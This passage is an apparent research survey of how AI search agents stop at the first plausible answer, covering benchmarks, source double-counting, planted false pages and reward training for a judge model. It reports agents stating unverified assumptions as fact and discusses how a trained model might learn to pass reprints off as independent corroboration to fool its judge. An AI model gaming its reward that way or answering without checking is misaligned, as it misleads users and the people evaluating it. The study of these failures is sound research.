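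Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was tested in three forms: as released, with worked examples in its prompt, and as four agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to search. Groundedness was low in every form, and the highest score was 0.27, for the model with worked examples and no search training. When agents lacked good evidence, refining a query or following up on a result led to it fastest, and repeating a query hardly helped.

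In the calibration results, the released model answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of its traces. Worked examples reduced this to 51.1%, and the trained agents averaged 35.3%, from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher. Search-R1 had the lowest rate, but in 18.7% of traces it found good evidence and still failed to answer. The trained agents' answers were right 31.6% of the time when given on good evidence and 8.4% when given on poor evidence.

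*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench for a much higher figure, reporting that trained search agents answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. That number appears in one sentence of a SeekBench appendix on the timing of answers and concerns the same four trained agents, but it does not fit the main results. The table for those agents gives 35.3% for what seems to be the same failure, and none of the four comes near 76.5%. The appendix passage splits trajectories by whether they had yet reached good evidence, so 76.5% may be the share of answers among trajectories that had not, but this is a guess, as Shao and colleagues do not say so. The 35.3% is the better figure to cite because it has a stated definition and a breakdown by agent. Both figures describe small models. The abstract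 of the conference version (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents as "tuned on Qwen2.5-7B".

SeekBench's overall calibration score also has an odd consequence for anyone interested in checking. For each trace it adds up the gap between how often the agent answers in each evidence state and how often an ideal agent would:

$$CE = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E = k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer} \mid E = k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|$$

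Here $\pi^*(k)$ is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds a clear page and then searches once more for an independent source gets a worse score, because it could have answered in state 2 and didn't. The local-history page about the footbridge would count as good evidence because it is clear and contains a year, so by this measure the agent should have stopped there.

### When the model already knows

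The most serious objection to both measures is that they count only retrieved text as evidence. If a model can reliably recall from training that a candidate meets a condition, its answer may be justified without a search for that condition, even if it counts as underverified. Some of the Ledger's conditions are also nearly trivial, such as the requirement that the answer to the rabbi question be a rabbi.

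Ko and colleagues found that answers with gaps in their retrieved support were right much less often than fully supported ones. Tongyi DeepResearch was right on about 79% of verified answers and 37% of underverified ones, and every other agent also showed a large difference. If the objection were correct and memory filled the gaps, the two rates should be nearly equal. However, hard questions are difficult both to verify and to answer, so the difference could partly reflect difficulty.

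Liu and Zhu remove that weakness by comparing agents on the same question. They ran six agents on 830 questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that suffice to derive each answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved such a document and others did not. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, so agents could almost never answer correctly from memory alone. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that memory may still have helped the successful agents write better queries.

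Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, separate these two uses of memory. They turned 1,350 traces from five agents into graphs showing which search results fed into later queries and the answer. A language model draws most of the links, and its graphs match human ones fairly well (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Content that comes from neither the question nor an earlier result counts as prior knowledge. They then tested how well features of the graphs separate right runs from wrong ones, using AUC, the chance that a feature ranks a random right run above a random wrong one (guessing scores 0.5). On one benchmark, the features combined reached an AUC of 0.840 when prior knowledge was counted only in the support for the answer, and 0.777 when it was counted anywhere in the run. A guess from memory that only leads to a search seems to do less harm than one that goes into the answer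 unchecked.

The same holds for conditions. On BrowseComp, whether a condition appeared in the queries that led to the answer predicted whether the answer was right (0.764), but whether the agent had ever mentioned the condition in a query did not (0.459, no better than chance). An agent can look into a condition, abandon that line of search, and then answer as if it had verified the condition.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) offers a simpler test of whether the model names the right answer before that answer appears in any retrieved text. This helps identify right answers that came from memory. The test checks only for the right answer, so it misses agents that guess wrongly and then search for support.

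So on these benchmarks, prior knowledge justifies few underverified answers. But the benchmarks' designers mostly chose questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and Shao and colleagues removed every question that an agent got right without searching. People also ask search agents many easier questions. Prior knowledge may justify a much larger share of underverified answers to those, but none of these studies measures that share.

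### Models grading models

Shao and colleagues had three experts annotate 190 traces and compared their annotations with those of model evaluators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.811 among the experts and 0.731 between the experts and GPT-4.1-mini. That is decent agreement, but it shows only that the model applied the instructions much as people did. The instructions themselves have a gap, because the evaluator judges a search result against the query that produced it rather than the user's question. An agent that has answered only the first half of a two-part question can therefore be in a "good" state, while one that pieces an answer together from several partial results may never reach that state.

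Ko and colleagues also checked their evaluator against human judgments on 30 answers, half of them verified by the Ledger. Three of eight annotators judged each answer, and the majority agreed with the Ledger every time. To keep the task manageable, however, the researchers sampled only traces with fewer than six searches or page visits, while agents such as Tongyi DeepResearch averaged more than 40 turns. The check therefore provides little evidence about long traces, where an evaluator has more chances to make mistakes.

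The rabbi trace shows how the Ledger can err. It correctly labelled "Fuchs" as underverified, but for a bad reason. It counted the wedding snippet as proof that Fuchs had worked in Philadelphia. The only condition it marked as refuted was that he had held both posts by August 2024, because he took a job in Florida that summer, which has no bearing on where he worked earlier. Without that spurious objection, the wrong answer would have been labelled fully verified. The Ledger also treats pages as accurate and does not check whether two of them share an evidence root. Such errors make the underverified rate too low, while conditions that the evaluator misreads or that need no source make it too high.

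*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) relied more on people. The researchers collected 2,790 traces from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each running in two agent frameworks. Language models flagged possible errors, and two experts checked each one and added others. The experts ignored failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected. They still found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of all traces and in 36.9% of the successful ones.

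These errors include faulty calculations and misread questions, so 67.7% is not a rate of premature acceptance. Gaps in evidence were the most common error, though. Runs with these gaps were less likely to fail than runs with rarer errors, such as a missed check or anchoring on an early idea. One explanation is that strong models often fill a gap correctly from memory, in which case the objection about prior knowledge would apply more strongly to them than to the small models in SeekBench.

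### Questions with several right answers

Benchmarks usually list one correct answer per question. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for other correct answers. They had five search models answer each of 49,938 training questions 16 times and excluded the answers that matched the listed one. Four stronger models then judged whether the evidence in each remaining run supported its answer, and an alternative counted if at least three judged that it did. People agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 alternatives.

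By this test, 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, one of the sets in SeekBench, have more than one valid answer, compared with 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2Wiki. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for both Warner Bros. and Columbia, so the owner could be Warner Music Group or Sony. In other cases, the answers disagree less. For one place of death, the official answer is Constantinople and the alternative is a palace in Constantinople.

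Valid answers missing from the benchmark affect the accuracy figures more than the underverified rates, because the Ledger compares an answer with the question's conditions and never with the official answer. Ko and colleagues reviewed 37 answers that the Ledger had verified but the benchmark had marked wrong, all from the larger ReAct agent with the live ledger. Using ChatGPT and web search, they concluded that 24 were valid. Counting those as right would raise that agent's accuracy by about 11 points.

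The effect is more direct in SeekBench. Its evaluator marks results as unclear when they mention several things that could match the query, so an agent that gives one valid answer to an ambiguous question can look overconfident. Shao and colleagues removed ambiguous questions where an agent got full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. The Crowell question could remain after this filtering. An agent that answers "Warner Music Group" and stops has a supported answer, and whether it stopped too early depends on whether the user wanted to know about Sony.

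### Newer models

Most of these traces come from models that were already old by late 2026. Liu and Zhu's August 2026 study includes three large open-weight models: GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 answered 83.5% of questions. About 17% of those answers were wrong, and in roughly a quarter of the wrong ones the agent had not retrieved any document that would settle the question. So about 4% of its answers were wrong and lacked such a document, close to the 6% for Tongyi DeepResearch. In the rest of the wrong cases, a decisive document was among the search results, but the agent didn't open it, misread it or needed a second one, or the grader rejected the format of a correct answer. The standard is lenient, since a document counts as retrieved even if the agent saw only a snippet of it.

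For newer closed models, the nearest evidence is *DOGBENCH*, from September 2026. Liu, Silva and colleagues gave seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, a software repository and a change to it, and asked them to make any documentation updates the change required. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent stopped before reaching the decisive file and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page and never looked for others that the change affected. Run length had no clear relationship to these faults, because an agent could stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing. The agents had no web access, so these rates may not carry over to web search, but they show the same habit in much stronger models. None of these studies covers models released after September 2026.

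## How often do agents count one source as two?

The studies in the last section check whether retrieved text supports an answer, but not whether two supporting pages got their information from the same place. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 256 logged answers from Yuanbao, a public search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed Tencent's own correctness check. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several web addresses for the main claim, all of which traced back to the same original source.

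### What counts as one root

Zhao and colleagues give a language model written rules for grouping an answer's citations by root. The number of websites is irrelevant. Two pages share a root if

- one reposts the other, or paraphrases it without gathering any facts of its own
- both reprint the same press release, data sheet or wire story (a news agency's report that many papers carry)
- both are channels of one organisation
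- both take their figures from the same dataset.

Two pages that take a town's population from the same census table would share any error in the table.

Two reporters who each attend a bridge's opening count as separate roots, even though they describe the same event, because if one writes down the wrong date, the other will probably still have the right one. A reprint of the mistaken report would repeat the error. An article that only repeats what "multiple outlets report" does not add a root.

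Copying is common enough for an agent to run into it by accident. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a program over 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' copies. They also classified 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. Fifty-two pairs carried the same wire story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release or statement, and one came from an aggregator. Shared text such as login notices caused the other 27, which were false matches.

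### Four ways to answer "1945"

The test for independent roots is one layer of a decision tree. A judge model checks an answer against the layers in order and stops at the first one the answer fails. The answer's label is the number of that layer, or 7 if it passes them all.

| Layer | Requirement | Yuanbao answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The main claim cites an existing page on the same subject | 23 |
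| 2. Several sources | At least two cited pages support the claim | 4 |
| 3. Independent roots | The supporting pages have at least two evidence roots | 85 |
| 4. Conflict | If the retrieved pages disagree, the answer acknowledges it | 32 |
| 5. Combination | If the pages agree, the answer keeps to what they establish; if they disagree, it says which page supports which position | 25 |
| 6. Adjudication | The answer weighs conflicting pages by authority, date and consistency | 2 |
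| | Passed every layer | 85 |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the tree with four runs that all answer "1945". A grader that checks only the answer would give all four full marks.

- Run A cites two pages with different roots, so it passes layer 3.
- Run B cites three pages with one root. It looks better supported than A, but it fails at layer 3.
- Run C retrieved a page that contradicts 1945 and ignores it. If its citations are otherwise independent, it fails at layer 4.
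- Run D cites a contradicting page as if it supported 1945. It also fails at layer 4, or at layer 2 if only one of its other citations gives that year.

Of the 144 Yuanbao answers that reached layer 4, just over 50 were based on search results that conflicted on the main claim, and 32 of those did not mention the conflict.

### How far the figure reaches

If we leave out the 27 answers that cited nothing valid or had only one supporting page, the share with a single root rises from 33% to 37%. This still misses some double counting, because layer 3 requires only two roots and the answers averaged about 6.5 citations. An answer that cited five copies of a wire story and one first-hand report would pass.

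Unlike the footbridge case, each audited run contains only one search, so the copies arrived together in the same set of results, not through a later confirmatory search. A query that names the answer might well turn up more copies, but we can't tell from this audit. It also covers only correct answers from a single service, with mainly Chinese data. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 28% to 39%, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how well these 256 labels agree with human judgments.

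They asked three open-weight models to write new answers from the same 256 sets of search results. Yuanbao's answers failed somewhere in the first three layers 44% of the time, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70% for Qwen3-8B and 84% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, many of the three models' failures may be missing citations, and nobody had filtered their answers for correctness.

### Do copies change what a model believes?

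A model can cite three copies of a report without giving them more weight than one. Metales and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to accept a claim when it is repeated. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each was true. The models had no other evidence, and almost never accepted a claim without a report. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

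| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

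Llama's acceptance rate for false claims rose from 6% to 71% when identical text appeared under three outlet names. It accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to be statistically significant, but the model accepted every false claim when the report was reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts almost any claim after reading it once.

The note about the shared source had no significant effect on the two smaller models, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate too far. If Gemini had counted the three copies as one report, the rate should have fallen back to 64%, its level for one report. Instead it fell to zero, and Gemini also rejected all the *true* claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources.

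By contrast, Kawada and Kellis found that models solving arithmetic problems largely discounted an exact repeat of a message. A second, distinct message that agreed with the first did count, but it added less than the first had. This is compatible with the earlier finding if models recognise a plain repeat but mistake a copy for a separate source when it carries a different name. That would be a problem for web search, where a copy nearly always appears under another site's name.

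Newer models do much better when someone tells them exactly how the sources are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, wrote problems with two sources that each issue three reports. Every report is right 65% of the time, and the problem states how closely a source's reports share their errors. This makes it possible to calculate the correct weight. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth

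- 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated
- 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3
- 1.3 if it is 0.6
- 1 if they are pure copies.

The researchers then told the models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all 744 problems with unrelated errors, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Their mean squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error the rule itself introduces, so both models must have been close to perfect without it. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. Counting each source once is therefore right for reprints but wrong for sources that overlap only partly, and on the web nobody states how correlated the sources' errors are.

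### Teaching a model to check for shared roots

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,160 runs for testing judge models. Logged answers alone were not enough, because only five of the 256 passed every layer after their sources disagreed. So they kept real questions and search results, added documents where needed (a second independent report, for example), and rewrote the answers so that each ended at a chosen point in the tree. Frontier models retraced the paths, and human experts decided which runs to keep.

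Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the exact label for 38.3% of these runs before training. The researchers first trained it to imitate a larger model's correct judgments, then rewarded it for correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy to 83.9%. On the layer for independent roots, its F1 score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored slightly higher overall, at 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters. Longer reasoning was not a reliable substitute for training, as GPT-OSS-120B fell from 59.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 50.1% at its highest.

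The trained judge's labels were then used as the reward for training another small model, Qwen3-8B, which received questions with fixed search results and wrote only the answers. The reward rose in equal steps from 0 for label 1 to 1 for label 7, with no reward for correctness. After 200 training steps, the mean label on 512 questions, as judged by a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had risen from 2.83 to 4.19.

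| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

Most of this gain came from learning to cite. Before training, 228 answers failed at the first two layers, and afterwards 24 did. Among answers that got past those layers, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. The share that failed for lack of independent roots fell from 43% to 35%, but the number of answers with several citations to one root rose from 123 to 172. These comparisons are rough because the two groups contain different questions.

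### The honest ceiling

Frozen search results limit how high a truthful answer can score, a limit Zhao and colleagues call the *honest ceiling*. If every retrieved page that supports a claim traces back to one press release, the ceiling is 3, because rewriting the answer cannot add a second original source. A higher score means either that the judge made a mistake or that the model has learned to pass off syndicated copies as corroboration.

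A simple way to test this is to find the questions whose pages have only one root and check whether any answers score above 3 after training. The paper describes this test but reports no result, so it is still unclear whether the reward taught the model to disguise copies.

The share of answers above label 3 rose from 31% to 62%, and the published labels fit two explanations. The model may have started to cite second roots that it used to overlook, or it may have learned which copies get past the judge, such as a reprint that drops the news agency's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the same six-layer tests to the same pages, so a well-hidden copy could fool it too. The share of answers at label 3 also rose, which is some evidence against wholesale cheating, since a model that had learned to fool the judge reliably should have left few answers there.

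The reward also has a flaw that does not depend on judge errors. An answer that cites only the original press release gets label 2 and a reward of 1/6. If the model adds two reprints of the same release, the label becomes 3 and the reward doubles to 1/3. This encourages the model to pad an answer with copies, even when the judge recognises every copy. An answer that cited only the council minutes for the footbridge would also get label 2, although one good record can be enough.

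### Notes that corroborate themselves

He and Yu's graph test, which requires independent items to share no root, is stricter than layer 3. Suppose one article reprints a wire story, and another uses the same story but also checks its main claim with the mayor. The two articles can count as independent under Zhao and colleagues' rules, but not under the graph test.

The strictness is useful for agents that keep notes. The footbridge agent might save "The footbridge opened in 1931" to long-term memory after its first answer. A month later, on another task, it retrieves the note, finds the same local-history page again, and sees two items that agree. It then saves a new summary saying that several sources give 1931. The next time, it has two notes and a web page that agree, though it has learned nothing new about the bridge since the first day. He and Yu warn that claims can corroborate themselves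 in this way through repeated retrieval and summarising, and that a stronger successor model may add plausible details.

In the graph, all these notes lead back to the local-history page and count as one root. If the agent later discovers that the page is wrong, the system can use the graph to withdraw support from every note that depends on it, except those with another valid source.

He and Yu checked their rules on 24 hand-written cases. Three involve false corroboration: duplicate records from one source, a three-step chain of derived notes, and records whose roots partly overlap. The graph rules blocked all three. A simpler rule that used only source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe cases in the full set. But the cases came with their roots already filled in and no language model took part, so the results show that the rules work as written, not that an agent can build the graph.

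### Shared authors and institutions

The author lists, affiliations and references in scientific papers provide some of this graph. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) uses them as proxies for independence. It rates each source's independence as High, Medium or Low according to how many authors and institutions the source shares with the others and how close they are in the citation network. Sources that overlap heavily get less weight.

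Researchers tested one system on a claim from a team at the company Kipu Quantum that a quantum algorithm ran faster than classical solvers. The system found four supporting papers, but Kipu had led all of them, and each shared at least four of the original paper's six authors. The two outside evaluations that directly assessed the algorithm both contradicted the claim, so the system reported no independent corroboration.

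That verdict seems right, but the proxies do not measure evidence roots. A team that runs a second experiment produces new evidence with its own root, even if its members and their commercial interest are the same. Their papers may share a bias, which can make agreement nearly as weak as copying does. Conversely, two teams of strangers can analyse the same faulty dataset and look entirely independent. Citations are also ambiguous, since a paper that refutes another has to cite it. One case study cannot show how often such ratings are wrong, and ordinary web pages like the two about the footbridge often list no authors or references to compare.

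### When a page does not name its source

All of these methods depend on knowing where a page got its facts, but pages often don't cite their sources. Under the layer 3 rules, the judge looks for near-identical passages, the same specific numbers or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP". The footbridge travel page cites no source and shares little with the local-history page except a year. The rules include no verdict for an unknown origin, so the judge must still answer "pass" or "fail", and it would probably pass the pair. Because of hidden copying like this, the true share for Yuanbao could be well above 33%. Original reporting can also look like copying, since two reporters at the same press conference will print the same quotations.

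Software helps identify copied sources mainly when they keep the original wording. The detector that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites produced by three language models. In a simulated news stream, hiding the detected copies from a model reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, but had no effect when the copies were reworded.

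A second detector compares names, numbers and dates, which a rewriter usually keeps. It caught between 81% and 91% of the machine rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 pairs (17%) of real news articles that drew on the same source. A journalist working from a press release usually adds a few names and figures, which make the article look like separate reporting.

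A better detector would not remove the problem entirely. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) has a proof of this, and the argument is short. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and two reports, each right 80% of the time, that both answer "yes". If the second report is a clone of the first, the correct confidence is 80%. If the two are independent, it is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 94\%$$

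The reports look identical in both cases. Any fixed rule that uses only their content and individual reliability must return the same number both times, so it is wrong at least once. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) concludes that correct weighting needs information about how the reports depend on each other. An agent could get this information from a link, a pair of publication dates, or the original record.

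When an agent cannot find out where pages got a claim, the cautious default is not to count pages that name no source as corroboration. The graph test of He and Yu permits this, but it would also exclude many accurate pages whose writers don't say how they know.

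## What happens when the first plausible page is false?

In the footbridge trace, the agent accepted a page that stated a wrong year and never opened the council minutes. *DRNOISE* tests agents in this situation with 100 research tasks. An agent can solve each task by piecing together records, but each task also has one added page that directly states a false answer.

### One false page among true records

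One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made all three of its shipments that month on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no single page gives it. An agent can work it out from a chain of records that starts with a directory listing Brindle under the vendor code V-73. Other records in the chain show when each vendor's certification expires, which shipments belong to which vendor, and when each shipment was due and arrived. A second chain leads to the same answer through payment accounts and gate logs.

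The false page is a short review in a trade publication. It names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions but cites no records. It contains no hidden instructions to the agent and looks like any other trade article. An agent that combined the records would find that Orison did not qualify.

The tasks cover ten kinds of question, such as finding the latest qualifying date, ranking candidates or adding up costs. Their 1,650 true records are in a larger collection of unrelated pages. Each agent attempted every task three times with the false page and three times without it, while the rest of the collection stayed the same. Agents could search up to 100 times per task, and each search returned extracts from five pages.

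*Conditional deference* measures how often the false page wins. Among the tasks an agent solves without the page, it is the share on which the agent gives the page's answer once the page is there. If $C$ is the set of tasks solved without the page and $D$ is the set on which the agent gives the false answer with it, then

$$\text{conditional deference} = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C|}$$

| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it | Drop in points | Conditional deference |
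|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7.3 points, but it had solved just 13% of the tasks to begin with.

Most of the agents' wrong answers matched the extra page, whereas mere distraction would have produced scattered errors. In one GPT-5.4 run, 87 of the 100 answers were the planted one, 12 were right, and one was wrong in some other way. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a match there could be an ordinary error. But those questions don't explain the result, because GPT-5.4 also switched to the false answer on at least 62 of the 71 other tasks it had solved without the page.

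The effect also appeared in a different agent framework, the open-source research agent MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. When the designers replaced the search engine with one that matches words rather than meanings, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false page, and it got all 23 wrong when the page was present.

### What the agent had seen when it stopped

With the false page in the collection, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 of 100 runs, down from 45, but still retrieved at least one true record in every run.

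This is probably largely because the agent finds an answer and stops checking, but the count of complete chains is an imperfect measure. Without the false page, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks but completed a chain on only 45, so it got at least 36 right answers without completing either chain. It may have combined parts of the two chains or guessed well from partial records.

The designers of *DRNOISE* also read three traces closely, and the agent went wrong differently in each.

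- **Too little evidence.** The task asked for a code name. Both of the agent's searches returned the same five pages: the false one and four records that left the question open. The agent stopped there and gave the false answer. Without the false page, it had made four searches and answered correctly.
- **Evidence against the answer.** The task asked for a branch whose battery storage was online in June. The agent retrieved a record showing that the battery at the Brookmere branch was under maintenance that month, and still answered Brookmere.
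- **Evidence for the right answer.** In another supplier task, the agent made nine searches, compared with five when the false page was absent. By the seventh, it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition. It also had a record that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The ninth search returned the late delivery again. The agent answered Rook Machining.

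The code-name run is premature answer acceptance in its simplest form. The Palisade run is a different failure because the agent had enough evidence but didn't use it. Three hand-picked traces cannot show how common either failure is.

### Finding the records or weighing them

To find the source of the failures, the designers changed one thing at a time for GPT-5.4. The baseline is a single run, which did slightly worse than the three-run average above.

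| Change | Right answers out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 20% |
| Rule requiring two supporting records | 64 | 21% |
| A page stating the right answer replaces one chain | 63 | 36% |
| All the records and the false page supplied at once | 91 | 8% |

The general instruction tested whether the agent only needed a reminder to make sure that the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". This is roughly what most people would write, and it more than doubled the number of right answers, but the agent still got 72 tasks wrong. The instruction also has a gap, because an agent can count the false page's bare statement as support.

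The two specific instructions close this gap. One warns the agent that some pages may be summaries that state an answer directly, and that the underlying records take priority if the two conflict. The other forbids answering from a single summary and requires at least two records. The large improvement shows that GPT-5.4 can usually find and use the records when told to look for them. But whoever wrote these instructions knew what the trap was. On the open web, a careful summary is sometimes right where a raw record is misleading, and nobody tells the agent which case it is in. The designers call these instructions probes rather than defences.

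Replacing one chain with a page that states the right answer raised accuracy to 63, so the effort of joining records was a large part of the obstacle. But the agent still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false page, even though the collection now held an equally direct page stating the right one.

When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once and didn't have to search, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. In the ordinary run, it had switched to the false answer on 68 tasks it could otherwise solve. At least $68 + 91 - 100 = 59$ of those must be among the 91, so in most cases the model could resolve the conflict when it had all the records. The loss mainly arises during the search, while the agent is still deciding what to look for, what to keep in mind and when to stop. This comparison can't separate the effects of those decisions.

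The designers also varied the kind of page that carried the false claim. An anonymous, hedged forum post lowered conditional deference to 54%. An official audit report left it at 83%, about the same as with the trade review. So GPT-5.4 does discount a visibly weak source, but not nearly enough, and a false page can mislead it without any special authority.

### Why a larger budget may not help

*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model of how such a search can fail. Suppose the agent has seen the false answer, and that refuting it takes $m$ stages. For Orison Fabrication, the stages might be finding its vendor code, finding its shipments and finding one that arrived late. Before each stage, the agent stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. If it continues, the search succeeds, and an agent that completes every stage answers correctly. The chance of continuing through all the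 stages is $(1-s)^m$, so

$$P(\text{false answer}) = 1 - (1-s)^m$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $m = 3$, this is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. An agent with only a 10% chance of stopping at each of ten stages does about as badly (65%), because small chances of stopping add up over a long chain.

The number of searches allowed does not appear in the formula. As long as the limit covers the first lookup and the $m$ stages, raising it from ten searches to a hundred doesn't change the result, because the agent stops without using the extra searches.

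The same agent can have a perfect record when the false page is absent. In the model, it stops early only after seeing a direct answer, so without one it always completes the chain. An evaluator who tests the agent on a collection without the false page therefore learns nothing about $s$. The model shows only that an agent can do perfectly without the false page and badly with it, but the table above shows a similar gap, with DeepSeek V4 Flash solving 89% of the tasks in one condition and 1% in the other.

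Real searches sometimes find nothing. In a more general version of the model, each continued search succeeds with a probability of at least $p$. Even with an unlimited budget, the worst-case chance of a false answer is then

$$1 - \left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s + (1-s)p}\right)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and the other numbers unchanged, this rises to 84%, because each failed search gives the agent another chance to stop. This is the worst case, where every early stop produces the false answer. Nobody has measured $s$, $p$ or $m$ for a real agent. Both formulas also assume that an agent uses any refutation it finds, which the agent in the Rook Machining trace did not do.

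Still, the model suggests two ways to reduce the risk. Cutting the chain from three stages to one lowers it from 66% to 30%, and halving the chance of stopping at each stage lowers it to 39%. The page that stated the right answer did something like shortening the chain for GPT-5.4, and the specific instructions did something like reducing the chance of stopping.

### When other pages state the truth

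An earlier benchmark suggests that agents also fail for reasons other than how hard the truth is to find in these tasks. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, had GPT-5 write four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and removed the questions the model could answer without searching. For each of the remaining 587 questions, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first set of search results.

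In the worked example, the question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles on different sites give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, says the usual figure was misreported, and cites a study that doesn't exist. An agent only has to notice that several sources disagree with one.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. These are all old models now. Their prompt had warned them that individual articles might contain fabrications and told them to cross-reference sources where possible, so a general warning was not enough here either.

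GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so the contradiction led to hardly any extra checking, although the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. The false article shortened GPT-5.4's search but not GPT-5's, possibly because a direct answer let GPT-5.4 skip a long chain of records in its benchmark but saved GPT-5 little work in the other. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence (the next section discusses why confidence stays high). GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the same wrong answer.

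Shah and Ozgur also had people answer 50 questions from one of the worlds, using the same search tool. They scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is small, and 93% of 50 is not a whole number, so it is unclear how many answers were scored. Each question also appeared in both conditions, which could have helped people spot the false claim. Shah and Ozgur use the result only to show that the questions can be answered despite the false article. It is good evidence for that, but weak evidence about how much better people are than agents.

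They suspect that the agents put too much trust in whichever result comes first, but they tested only the first position. Later work counts against this explanation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the rank of a planted page made little difference to whether agents endorsed its claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that rank had limited influence on agents that write long research reports.

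Zhu and colleagues report a finding that resembles the Rook Machining trace. Models consistently classified the planted documents as misleading when asked to check them in isolation, but research agents could still include the false conclusions in their reports. Models are apparently much better at recognising a bad document when asked about it than at questioning it during a long task.

### True pages that answer a different question

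The first plausible page can be accurate and still mislead an agent. For example, the agent may mistake the date on a building's foundation stone for the year the building opened.

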